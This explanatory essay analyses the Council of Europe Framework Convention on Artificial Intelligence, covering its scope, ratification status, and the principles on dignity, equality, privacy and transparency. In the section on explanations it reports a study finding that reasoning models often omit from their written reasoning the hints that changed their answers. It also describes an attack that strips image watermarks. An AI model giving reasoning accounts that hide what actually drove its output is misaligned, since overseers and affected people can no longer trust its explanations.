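# The general principles of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

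## What the treaty is and how strictly its principles bind

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is an international treaty about the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, which drew it up, is an organisation of 46 European states. It is separate from the European Union, and its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Articles 7 to 13 contain seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy; transparency and oversight; accountability and responsibility; equality and non-discrimination; privacy and personal data protection; reliability; and safe innovation (Council of Europe, 2024).

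A state that ratifies the Convention becomes a Party once the treaty is in force for it, and must then put these principles into effect domestically. Some principles oblige a Party to secure a result, others oblige it only to work towards one, and the last principle is little more than an invitation to act.

### Origin, scope and status

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, set up an expert committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's form to the committee's December 2020 study. The negotiators chose a framework convention, which lays down broad principles and leaves states considerable discretion over how to carry them out, rather than an ordinary convention, which imposes fairly concrete duties and gives people rights.

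A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence then wrote the text. According to the Explanatory Report, the official commentary published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the EU and eleven non-European states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, took part alongside the member states. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry also took part, as observers, although the smaller drafting group met in confidence. According to the Council of the EU, the committee approved the text at its session of 11 to 14 March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May.

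The Convention covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under Article 3, a Party must apply the whole Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that runs a benefits system under contract to a city. For all other private actors, the Party must address the risks, but it may choose between applying the principles to them and taking other appropriate measures, and it must declare its choice.

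The Convention does not cover national defence. A Party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The Convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake (Explanatory Report, paragraph 32). It does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with someone's rights.

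No state is yet a party to the Convention. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026: fifteen member states of the Council of Europe, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three. The Convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since these conditions were met. Even if the remaining four ratifications came in December 2026, it could not be in force before 1 April 2027.

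### Article 6 and the room it leaves

Under Article 6, which opens the chapter on the principles, each Party "shall implement" them in a manner appropriate to its own legal system and its other obligations under the Convention. A Party therefore has some choice in how it implements the principles, but it cannot opt out of any of them. Article 34 allows only one reservation (a statement by which a state limits what it accepts in a treaty), and its sole purpose is to let federal states respect the division of powers between their central and regional governments.

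The chapter usually requires Parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. A Party can do this with new rules or existing ones, and either may be equally sufficient, according to paragraph 17 of the Explanatory Report. A general equality statute or data protection act that does not mention AI is enough if it covers what people do with AI systems. Under paragraph 20, measures can also take the form of guidance, circulars, internal procedures, industry agreements and case law, so a government could try to ratify without passing new legislation.

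Even a Party that wants to keep its existing rules should, under paragraph 18 of the commentary, first assess the risks that AI poses in a given context and then decide whether those rules are enough. For example, a state's employment law may let rejected applicants sue for discrimination but require them to show how the employer reached its decision. If the employer's software gives no reasons, the law may be useless to them even though it formally covers their case, and the state won't know unless it checks. Only the commentary calls for this assessment, but the treaty text makes little sense without one. Article 1(2) requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how probable the harm is, so a Party has to estimate both before it can choose a suitable measure.

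This graduated approach has no fixed risk levels. The first public draft, of June 2022, distinguished significant from unacceptable risk and attached bans to the unacceptable level, but the negotiators had dropped the levels by the next draft. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sorts systems into categories such as "high-risk" and sets duties for each category. Stoyanova argues that this difference alone does not show that the Convention protects people less, because a system on the Act's high-risk list can escape the label if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", and lawyers can argue at length over what that means. The Convention has no such test for whether its principles apply. This is a fair point about which systems are covered, but it does not settle how much protection the Convention requires for a covered system, and paragraph 17 leaves the balancing of competing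 interests to each Party.

The principles also create no new human rights. Paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report states that the aim is to make existing human rights obligations effective where AI is involved. A Party's duties therefore depend in part on which human rights treaties it has already joined. Norway is subject to the European Court of Human Rights and Canada is not, so the "applicable" international law in Articles 10 and 11 differs between them. Under Articles 21 and 22, a Party may not use the Convention to lower existing protection, but it may provide more.

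### How much weight the Explanatory Report carries

Much of this is based on the Convention's Explanatory Report. The Explanatory Report states at the start that it "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the Convention, although it may help readers understand it.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and takes into account other rules of international law that bind the parties (Article 31). The interpreter may then use supplementary material, such as the preparatory work, to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity (Article 32). Stoyanova places the Explanatory Report under Article 32, because the negotiators settled it at the same time as the treaty, and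 thinks it may also count as context under Article 31.

In practice, the explanatory report will probably carry more weight than this suggests, because there is little else to consult. In the 1960s the Council of Europe rejected a proposal to publish the negotiating papers of its conventions. It agreed instead on explanatory reports, which help readers apply a treaty without revealing who argued for what. When Stoyanova asked for the AI committee's papers in 2025, the secretariat replied that the preparatory works were not publicly accessible. Apart from the explanatory report, readers have only the 2020 study and a few published drafts.

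For anyone writing national measures, the treaty's articles take precedence over the commentary. The commentary can illustrate what a word like "oversight" might cover, but its suggestions do not create duties, and a Party must still do what the text says it "shall" do.

### The operative words, article by article

No court or treaty body has yet applied these provisions, so how a Party could breach each one is a matter of interpretation. The wording still provides considerable guidance.

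| Article | Operative words | Kind of duty | What a Party could be faulted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, dignity and autonomy | "adopt or maintain measures to respect" | To have measures that serve respect | Having no measure that protects dignity or autonomy where AI threatens them |
| 8, transparency and oversight | "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" that adequate, tailored requirements "are in place" | To secure that requirements exist and fit the risk | Leaving a risky use without requirements, or with requirements plainly unsuited to it |
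| 9, accountability and responsibility | "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | To secure that someone answers for adverse impacts | A gap in the law that leaves nobody answerable |
| 10(1), equality and non-discrimination | "adopt or maintain measures with a view to ensuring" | To act towards a result | Having no measures, or measures that could not plausibly serve the aim |
| 10(2), overcoming inequalities | "undertakes to adopt or maintain measures aimed at" | A firm promise to act, with the outcome only as the aim | Stopping at a ban on unequal treatment |
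| 11, privacy and personal data | "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | To secure protection and effective safeguards | AI activities that escape privacy law, or safeguards that exist only on paper |
| 12, reliability | "take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | To encourage, where appropriate | Taking no step at all where the need is obvious |
| 13, safe innovation | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | An invitation | Very little; at most, refusing to consider it |

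The strongest verb is "ensure", but what a Party must ensure differs across the three articles that use it. Under Article 8 a Party must ensure that requirements exist, while under Article 11 it must ensure that people's privacy rights and data are protected, which is harder.

How strictly the principles bind depends on whether they are obligations of result or obligations of means. A state breaches an obligation of result if it does not achieve the outcome, however much it tried; it breaches an obligation of means only if it failed to make a proper effort. The Explanatory Report treats the general duty to protect human rights in Article 4 as an obligation of result (paragraph 38). Stoyanova finds this confusing, with good reason. If the required result were that no harm occurs, every state would be in breach all the time. Harm alone does not prove a breach under human rights law. It also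 matters whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, whether a measure could have made a difference, and whether it was reasonable to expect that measure. The result a state can owe is some regulation of the activity. Applied to Article 11, this means that a single leak of personal data from a public AI system would not put a Party in breach, but having no working safeguard against leaks would.

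The phrase "with a view to ensuring" in Article 10(1) creates a weaker duty than "to ensure" would. A country that took sensible measures in good faith would comply with this paragraph even if discrimination by AI systems persisted there. It might still violate the underlying ban on discrimination, which the Convention does not change.

The second paragraph of Article 10 became stronger during drafting. In the drafts of July and December 2023, the Parties were only "called upon" to adopt measures against inequality; in the final text, each Party "undertakes" to adopt or maintain them. The negotiators evidently saw a difference between the two wordings, and they kept the weaker one for Article 13. The strength of the wording also varies elsewhere in the treaty. Under Article 15(2), for instance, a Party need only "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which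 Stoyanova also reads as weaker than "ensure".

Article 7 is the hardest to interpret. In human rights law, a duty to "respect" normally requires the state not to interfere, which is narrower than a duty to protect people from one another. On that reading, Article 7 would mostly restrain public bodies. The commentary is much broader and extends to people's control over the use of AI in their lives (paragraph 55). A cautious government would plan for the broader reading, since Article 1(1) makes full consistency with human rights the purpose of the whole treaty.

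Articles 12 and 13 both omit "adopt or maintain". The omission makes little difference in Article 12, because Article 1(2) lets a Party use existing measures for every provision, and paragraph 87 of the Explanatory Report refers to measures "adopted or maintained" under Article 12. The duty in Article 12 is softer because it is qualified by "as appropriate" and "promote", and because quality and security requirements are only something the measures "could include". A Party does not breach Article 12 merely by lacking such requirements.

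Article 13 invites each Party to set up controlled environments for testing AI, which is hard to square with the "shall implement" of Article 6. The most natural way to reconcile the two is that a Party must seriously consider the invitation but may decline it. If a Party does set up such an environment, it must avoid adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (paragraph 92), so the Party has more discretion over whether to set one up than over how to run it.

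The French text is equally authentic, and its verbs differ slightly from the English ones. The English "ensure" becomes *veiller à ce que* ("see to it that") in Article 8 but *garantir* ("guarantee") in Articles 9 and 11. Article 7 is softer in French, where the measures are *en faveur du respect* ("in favour of respect") of dignity. Article 10(2) is stronger in French, where the aim is to *supprimer* ("eliminate") inequalities rather than "overcome" them. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty's terms are presumed to have the same meaning in each authentic language, so these differences do not create a separate duty for French-speaking Parties, but they are a reason not to rest a whole argument on one English verb.

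### Whether the principles are too general to constrain anyone

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which had taken part in the negotiations within the EU delegation, made this objection before the text was final. In a statement of 11 March 2024, the first day of the last negotiating session, the Supervisor warned that the draft was so general and "largely declarative" that states would inevitably apply it differently, undermining legal certainty and much of the purpose of a common treaty (EDPS, 2024). The Supervisor accepted that national legal systems need some flexibility, but was "deeply concerned" that the draft contained no red lines, meaning outright bans on particular uses of AI. The adopted text has none either, and Article 16(4) only requires each Party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the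 rule of law.

Civil society groups were harsher once the text was adopted. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which had represented the Council of Europe's Conference of international NGOs, complained in *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) of imprecise duties that would be hard to enforce and of commitments that "turn rights into general principles". The drafting history supports the last complaint. Early drafts gave people affected by AI rights to access the relevant records, to obtain human review and to know that they were dealing with a machine. The final text replaces these individual rights with duties on states.

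The drafters say they made the principles general on purpose. Paragraph 49 of the Explanatory Report describes them as overarching requirements for contexts that change quickly. Each is meant to express the reason behind a rule, so that states can apply it to systems that do not exist yet. The 2020 study also gave more practical reasons: detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would more readily agree to be bound by something looser. The evidence on the last point is mixed so far. The Convention has signatures from four continents, but no state had ratified it two years after it opened for signature.

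A stronger reply is that each Party is meant to fill in the principles from the detailed human rights law it already has (paragraph 51). PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, took this view of the draft and wanted terms such as "the rule of law" read by the standards of the European Court of Human Rights and the Venice Commission, the organisation's advisory body on constitutional law. Stoyanova agrees that abstract duties need not be weak, but she doubts that human rights law can yet supply much detail about AI. When she wrote in 2025, the European Court of Human Rights had not decided a case on harm from an AI system, and the nearest judgments concerned facial recognition and mass surveillance. She also expects courts to draw on the Convention's principles as they develop human rights law.

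Both sides are right, but about different articles. Discrimination and data protection law are well established and detailed, at least in Europe, so a European government can derive fairly exact duties from Articles 10 and 11, and an outside reviewer can check whether it meets them. Governments have much less settled law to draw on for reliability or for what counts as "adequate" transparency, so the Supervisor's prediction that states will diverge looks sound. A government implementing Article 8 will have to decide what "adequate" means for each kind of system and write that down in a form that others can test.

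## The principles that protect people: dignity, equality and privacy

Articles 7 (dignity), 10 (equality) and 11 (privacy) protect people directly. Equality and privacy have been protected by law for decades, so a government's main task there is to check that this law covers what AI systems do. There is far less law on dignity, and Article 7 gives no examples of measures to protect it.

### Dignity and autonomy (Article 7)

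Article 7 requires only that each Party adopt or maintain measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy" in relation to AI activities. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines dignity as the inherent worth of every person, whatever their background or circumstances (paragraph 54). The drafters put dignity first because all Parties already accept it as a basis of human rights. That made the principle easy to agree on, but it doesn't specify which practices officials must stop.

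Paragraph 53 states more specifically that AI activities should not dehumanise people, undermine their agency or reduce them to "mere data points". The danger is that officials treat the data as all there is to know about a person, not that they hold data at all, which every public service does. Suppose a housing office ranks homeless applicants by a score based on past records, and its staff must follow the ranking. Even if the scores are right on average, a woman who fled a violent partner last week may rank low because nothing in her file shows it, and the staff cannot act on what she tells them.

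The drafters also warn against anthropomorphising AI systems (giving them human traits) "in a way which interferes with human dignity". Because of that qualification, a Party need not stop a railway company from giving its booking assistant a name and a friendly voice. The commentary does not explain when human traits go too far. Perhaps the drafters feared that officials would give a machine's statements the same weight as a person's. They may also have been thinking of a lonely or very young user who believes a chatbot's professions of love. Paragraph 55 supports the second reading, because it gives AI systems' capacity for "imitation and manipulation" as the reason for mentioning autonomy.

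The same paragraph defines autonomy as the capacity for self-determination, meaning that people can make their own choices without coercion and live freely. Paragraph 47, on democracy, distinguishes agency (forming an opinion and acting on it) from influence (affecting decisions that others make on one's behalf). Paragraph 55 also requires that people have "control over the use and impact" of AI in their lives. No state could deliver that literally, because people can't opt out of some systems, such as the software a tax authority uses to detect fraud. A workable reading is that people keep a real choice where there is an alternative, and otherwise have a way to influence the decision.

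The 2020 feasibility study accepted in principle that autonomy includes a right to refuse to deal with an AI system, at least for decisions that significantly affect someone's life. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) included, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. The July 2023 draft kept that option, but it was gone by December. Stoyanova notes that the Explanatory Report does not mention refusal either, but argues that human rights obligations could still include it in some contexts. A Party can therefore comply with Article 7 without providing a general right to refuse. It would be wise to let people refuse where dealing with a machine would itself be an indignity, for instance when a hospital tells a patient that they are dying.

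Protection against manipulation also shrank. The January 2023 draft protected people's ability to reach informed decisions free from "undue influence, manipulation or detrimental effects". The July draft, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had no separate article on dignity and dealt with manipulation only in the article on democratic processes. The December draft restored the dignity article in almost its present wording, but put manipulation in square brackets, which mark text that the negotiators had not agreed on. The word does not appear in the final treaty. This history gives a government only a weak argument for ignoring, for example, a shopping assistant designed to exploit compulsive buyers, because overriding someone's choice by manipulation is about as clear an interference with autonomy as there is,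 and the commentary expressly mentions manipulation.

Since Article 7 names no measures, a government has to identify them by their effect: a measure counts if it prevents or limits treatment that degrades people or takes away their choices. Several kinds of existing rule would qualify:

- a duty on officials to hear a person before they act on an automated score;
- a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which Article 15(2) covers separately;
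- consumer law against aggressive selling, if it reaches chatbots;
- design rules for companion chatbots, especially for children, whose vulnerabilities each Party must take into account under Article 18;
- a ban on a particular degrading use.

Mentioning dignity in a national AI strategy is not enough unless it changes what somebody does. A reviewer should ask for an example of a decision that the rule changed. Other signs of failure are that staff are not allowed to depart from a system's output, or that no authority has the power to take up complaints about manipulative products. Where a private company supplies the product, the assessment also depends on the Party's declaration about the private sector.

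The French title of the article refers to *autonomie personnelle*. The European Court of Human Rights has also used the term "personal autonomy" in its case law on private life since *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002), so European governments can draw on at least that body of judgments.

### The ban on discrimination (Article 10, paragraph 1)

Under the first of Article 10's two paragraphs, each Party must have measures "with a view to ensuring" that AI activities respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination, as existing law provides for them. Paragraphs 72 and 73 of the Explanatory Report list the main sources of that law, including the UN human rights covenants, the EU's equality directives and the inter-American conventions.

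Discrimination law differs between Parties, even within Europe. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the other rights in that treaty. Protocol No. 12 extends the ban to every right in national law, but it binds only the states that have ratified it. Each government therefore has to start by listing its own obligations.

It then has to check whether they cover the ways AI systems become biased. Paragraph 75 identifies five sources of bias. The examples and measures in this table are illustrations.

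| Source of bias | Example | A measure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own stereotypes | A team assumes that good careers have no gaps, which penalises mothers | Outside review of the criteria; more varied teams |
| The model on which the system is built | A hiring tool inherits a language model's association of nursing with women | Testing the finished tool as well as the underlying model |
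| The training data, or how developers group and evaluate data | A skin cancer detector has seen few dark-skinned patients, and neither has the benchmark used to test it | Checks on who is in both sets of data |
| Use in the real world, including attacks and further learning | Police patrol where software predicts crime, record more crime there and feed the records back in | Monitoring after launch |
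| Automation and confirmation bias in users | A caseworker approves whatever the system suggests | Time, training and authority to disagree |

A state that regulates only training data would miss most of this. However, according to paragraph 75, Parties need only "consider" appropriate solutions, which may be regulatory or technical.

In its entry on training data, paragraph 75(c) gives the example of a data set that is "accurate or not sufficiently representative", where "accurate" is clearly a mistake for "inaccurate". Anyone who copies the list into national guidance should correct it. Accurate data can also produce unfair results, however, when it records past unfairness.

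Paragraph 76 calls that problem social bias, meaning a failure to account for past or present inequalities in society. Technical bias arises when machine learning adds a bias that was not in the data, as when developers tune a model for the best overall accuracy and make it worse for a small minority. Engineers can often fix technical bias once they have measured it, but they cannot fix social bias by fitting the data more closely. If a hospital predicts who needs extra care from what it spent on patients in the past, a more accurate model will only reproduce more closely the neglect of patients who had trouble getting treatment. Someone has to decide what the system should predict instead, and that is partly a political choice.

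### Overcoming inequalities (Article 10, paragraph 2)

In the second paragraph, each Party "undertakes" to act against inequalities so that outcomes are "fair, just and equitable", but only in ways consistent with its existing human rights obligations. It is disputable how far this goes beyond equal treatment, because the commentary supports both sides. According to paragraph 77, a Party should not only ban unjustified less favourable treatment but also tackle "structural and historical inequalities", where appropriate after hearing from the people affected. According to paragraph 78, however, a Party can comply by applying its existing frameworks to AI, and paragraph 13 states that the Convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations. A sceptical government might therefore conclude that the second paragraph adds nothing to the first.

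A bare ban on discrimination is not enough, because each Party has promised measures aimed at overcoming inequalities. A Party's existing obligations affect which measures it may or must choose, but it must have some. What this requires varies by country. A state that has joined the UN disability convention must already provide accessible services to disabled people, and must now make sure that AI-run services are accessible too. Where national law permits positive action but does not require it, a government may choose a different measure, but it must have one. In the United States, which has signed the Convention, constitutional law tightly restricts measures that classify people by race. If it ratified, it would have to address racial inequality largely through race-neutral measures, such as making public AI services work well in more languages.

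The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The January 2023 draft required Parties to ensure respect for equality and for the rights of "discriminated groups and individuals in vulnerable situations". The final treaty mentions individuals in vulnerable situations only in its preamble. The July draft introduced a separate paragraph on inequalities that only "called upon" Parties to adopt "special measures or policies" aimed at "eliminating" inequalities and achieving "equal outcomes". In UN treaties on racial discrimination and on women, "special measures" means preferential treatment that speeds up equality.

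The December 2023 draft already used the firmer "undertakes". Stoyanova records no change to the paragraph in that draft, but the published text shows one. It also removed "special measures" and replaced "eliminating" with "overcoming" and "equal" with "equitable". The Council of Europe's draft of March 2024 then added "or maintain", so that existing programmes can count, and limited the duty to AI activities. Overall, the negotiators strengthened the commitment but made its content narrower and vaguer.

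The French version, which is as authentic as the English, is narrower still in one respect. In English, a Party takes measures against inequalities "in relation to" AI activities. This could include using AI to reduce inequality elsewhere, for instance by identifying districts where few people claim a benefit they are entitled to. In French, the aim is to *supprimer les inégalités dans les activités*, or eliminate inequalities *in* the AI activities themselves. On that wording, the benefit project would count only if AI activities were a source of the inequality. The Council of Europe corrected the French text in April 2025, so older copies are out of date.

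Both versions cover inequality that AI systems produce or pass on, so a Party should start there. The wider English reading fits paragraph 77 better, since structural and historical inequalities mostly began outside AI. But a government would not comply under either reading if its only measure was a project of that kind and it did nothing about its own biased systems.

### The 2026 recommendation on equality

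The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States*, adopted on 4 March 2026, now gives European governments much more detailed guidance on equality and AI. It is not binding, and it is addressed to the organisation's 46 member states, not to other possible Parties such as Canada or Japan. Within Europe, it is the best available account of good measures under Article 10.

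It extends the idea of discrimination to proxies, which are apparently neutral facts that correlate with a protected characteristic, as a postcode may with ethnic origin. Removing ethnicity from the data is therefore no defence. Member states should introduce or maintain impact assessments that specifically consider equality, both before deployment and repeatedly afterwards. They should also start developing standards for discrimination audits and ensure that those who provide or use AI systems document what they did to prevent bias. In the preamble, the ministers recall that an AI system can comply with all AI-specific law and still discriminate in use. A certificate under the EU's AI Act therefore does not establish compliance with Article 10.

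Proof is often the hardest part of a discrimination case about AI, since a rejected job applicant, for example, rarely knows how the software works. The recommendation asks states to apply existing rules of evidence or consider new ones, including rules that shift the burden of proof to the defendant, notably where the claimant alleges that nobody took steps against bias. States should also consider giving equality bodies, the independent public agencies that enforce discrimination law, the right to obtain information about AI systems and test them. Where appropriate in the national context, these bodies should be able to go to court in their own name, which would help when no single victim can see the pattern of discrimination.

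The recommendation gives less detail on the second paragraph of Article 10. It mentions positive action as a way to help people participate fully in society and encourages the use of AI to detect unnoticed bias, but leaves the choice of programmes to each state. According to *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the Council of Europe's anti-discrimination committee, a collection of good practices or practical tools is due during the committee's 2024–2027 mandate. The page also lists separate policy guidelines for equality bodies. According to PPC Land's *Council of Europe unveils AI discrimination playbook for regulators*, these guidelines explain how equality bodies can use the EU's AI Act against discrimination in areas like welfare, recruitment and policing.

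A Party is probably failing under the first paragraph of Article 10 if its equality law formally covers AI but claimants cannot get the evidence they need and no public body can examine the system. The clearest sign of failure under the second paragraph is that the government can cite only its ban on discrimination when asked for its measures against inequality.

### Privacy and personal data (Article 11)

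Article 11 requires each Party to ensure that people's privacy rights and personal data are protected, and that "effective guarantees and safeguards" are in place for individuals. Stoyanova calls the first duty substantive and the second procedural. For example, a law that limits what a hospital may do with scans serves the first duty, while a patient's right to see the data and complain to a regulator serves the second.

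The drafters did not define privacy. Instead, paragraph 81 lists five partially overlapping interests, which different legal systems protect to different degrees. AI can threaten each of them:

- **Limiting access to one's life and activities.** Cameras with facial recognition can follow a person across a city.
- **Keeping some personal matters secret.** A shop's software may infer a pregnancy from purchases before the customer has told anyone.
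- **Some control over one's personal data.** A developer may collect family photographs from the internet to train a model.
- **Protection of personhood, including identity and autonomy.** A cloned voice can say things its owner never said.
- **Intimacy and physical, psychological or moral integrity.** Software can turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude.

The list is useful for testing national law. Data protection statutes deal mainly with control over data, and they may be a poor remedy for someone whose classmates have shared a fake nude of them. That person may need criminal law or a civil claim. A Party need not protect all five interests equally, but a government that relies only on its data protection act to show that it complies with Article 11 has probably not checked whether its law protects the other interests.

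The article prescribes no particular rules, and paragraph 81 disclaims any intention to "endorse or require" specific regulatory measures, because a common code would have required some of the negotiating states to rewrite their law. In the EU, the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in itself, but other negotiating states had different traditions, and paragraph 83 states only that "most" of them have dedicated privacy or data protection laws.

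The commentary points to two models, Convention 108+ and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Convention 108+ is the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty as modernised by a 2018 protocol. It covers the public and private sectors, and states outside Europe can join. It gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Such a rule would also serve Article 7, because it requires someone to consider the person's views. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, with many exceptions, and requires organisations to collect no more data than they need and to use it for stated purposes. It can also apply to processing outside the EU if the data belong to people within it.

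Courts can interpret such rules broadly enough to cover AI. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the rule can apply to the agency even when the lender takes the final step.

Neither model is compulsory under Article 11. A Party that has joined Convention 108+ must apply it to AI because it is "applicable" law. A Party that has not joined must still protect privacy but may do so in some other way. The drafters state in paragraph 82 that the obligation requires Parties to take measures, so a state could not use a lack of applicable law as an excuse.

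The December 2023 draft included two weaker options on this point. One required safeguards only "if required under domestic and international legal obligations", which would have let a state without such obligations provide none. The other required only measures "that seek to" ensure protection. The whole article was in square brackets in December, although Stoyanova infers from the drafts that these duties were uncontested. By March 2024 the negotiators had dropped both options and replaced "data subjects", a term from data protection law, with "individuals". The safeguards therefore extend to people whose data nobody has processed, such as a tenant whom a landlord's software rejects because of data about the neighbours.

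The French text of the article protects *les droits à la vie privée*. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses the same phrase, *vie privée*, for "private life", and the Strasbourg court interprets it broadly. For states bound by the European Convention, the English "privacy rights" should be read just as broadly.

The choices left to a Party include whether to write special rules for AI, which authority supervises them and what exceptions to allow. Some exceptions would be a sign that the Party has failed to apply the principles. A blanket exemption for the police is one example, since ordinary police work falls within the Convention. Other signs of failure would be a regulator that cannot inspect a model, or a law that protects the data people hand over but not what a system infers from that data.

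Privacy law can also make it harder to comply with Article 10. To check whether a system treats ethnic minorities or disabled people worse, an auditor usually needs to know who belongs to these groups, and privacy law protects such data most strictly. The 2026 recommendation encourages states to review their laws on collecting equality data, while respecting privacy, and asks them to support cooperation between equality bodies and data protection authorities. The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions. A Party that forbids all use of such data may satisfy Article 11 but be unable to tell whether it is meeting Article 10.

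## The principles for systems and those who run them

The other four principles concern AI systems and the organisations that build, sell and use them: transparency and oversight (Article 8), accountability (Article 9), reliability (Article 12) and safe innovation (Article 13). In January 2023, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) made all four firm duties, but only Articles 8 and 9 still are.

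### Transparency (Article 8)

Each Party must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" tailored to the context and the risks. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report describes transparency as openness and clarity in how AI activities are governed. A system's operation should be understandable to "appropriate artificial intelligence actors", such as its developer and operator, and to other people "where necessary and appropriate" (paragraph 57). A Party could therefore require very little public disclosure about a low-risk system.

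Paragraphs 57 and 58 list many kinds of information that a rule could cover, but mostly leave open who should receive what. A sensible division would be:

- for staff who use the system, its purpose, its known limitations and the assumptions behind its design;
- for regulators and auditors, the origin of the data, the training and testing methods, and the risks that the developer found and dealt with;
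- for people affected by an important decision, the fact that a system processed their information, how far it automated the decision, and the risks;
- for the public, what the system is for and how its owner tested it.

A government should start by requiring record-keeping, because nobody can disclose records that don't exist. It can put this requirement into its purchasing contracts without passing a law.

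Disclosure may conflict with trade secrets, privacy, national security or the independence of judges, and paragraph 62 requires Parties to strike "a proper balance". Parties can often do this by disclosing different things to different people. A tax authority need not publish the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check, since fraudsters would avoid it, but an auditor bound to secrecy should be able to see it. A Party has not struck a balance if a supplier's contract stops even the auditor from seeing the pattern.

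### Explanations and how far to trust them

The commentary divides transparency further into explainability and interpretability. Explainability is the capacity to give an understandable reason why a system produced an output (paragraph 60). Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how the system reaches its outputs (paragraph 61). If a bank publishes its whole scoring formula but never tells a rejected customer which entries counted against her, the system is interpretable but she has no explanation. Another bank might list the main factors in each refusal even though nobody fully understands its model.

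Paragraph 60 suggests such a list of factors for sensitive fields like healthcare, immigration and criminal justice. It also makes explanations subject to technical feasibility and the state of the art, and paragraph 61 acknowledges that even a system's designers often cannot trace how it reached a particular result. A Party therefore does not have to require explanations that are technically impossible, but a rule based on today's methods will soon require too little as those methods improve.

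An exact list of factors is easy to produce for a simple scoring system but harder for a large language model, which can write fluent reasons for its answers that may be wrong. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but a government cannot assume so without testing them.

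Paragraph 60 requires explanations to be "sufficiently understandable" and does not mention accuracy. A clear explanation that leaves out the decisive factor does not help someone challenge the decision. National rules should therefore require evidence that explanations match what the system does. One check is to change the factor that supposedly decided the case and see whether the output changes.

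The 2020 feasibility study proposed that public authorities should at least be able to audit systems that cannot be explained. The January 2023 draft accordingly required "auditability", but the word had been removed by July. Stoyanova finds no change in the transparency wording before December 2023, apparently overlooking this one. Audits now appear only as one of many options in paragraph 63. A Party that allows unexplained systems in sensitive fields should require auditability in its own law, because otherwise neither the person affected by a decision nor anyone else can check it.

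### Labels for AI-generated content

Article 8 expressly includes the identification of AI-generated content, a clause added late in the drafting. The December draft, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), had a separate paragraph, still in brackets, on measures to "enable detection and transparency" of such content. That paragraph referred to the article on democracy, which suggests the negotiators were thinking of elections. The final clause has no such link, so it also covers a fake video of a private person.

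Paragraph 59 mentions labelling and watermarking, and makes both subject to the availability of the techniques and their "proven effectiveness". This is a serious condition for watermarking, which usually means embedding a recognisable signature in the output. Kassis and Hengartner, in *UnMarker* (2025), built an attack on image watermarks that needs no knowledge of how a particular watermark works. After the attack, the best detection rate among the schemes they tested was 43%. Watermarks can still identify images whose makers have no reason to hide their origin, but someone determined to deceive can often remove them, so a missing watermark proves very little about where an image came from.

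A government would find it hard to justify doing nothing on the grounds that no technique for identifying AI-generated content is good enough, because under the treaty, requirements on identification must be in place. Some requirements don't depend on watermarks. For example, a state can oblige broadcasters, political parties and its own ministries to say when they publish realistic AI-generated images. It can then add technical marking for the kinds of content where tests show that it works. A law that orders all AI output to carry a watermark would achieve little if no one checks whether the marks survive ordinary editing.

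### Oversight, human and institutional

Paragraph 63 defines oversight broadly, as anything that monitors, evaluates or guides AI activities. Its examples include audits, regulators, ethical guidelines and awareness programmes. But the article itself calls for "requirements", so an awareness programme alone would not be enough.

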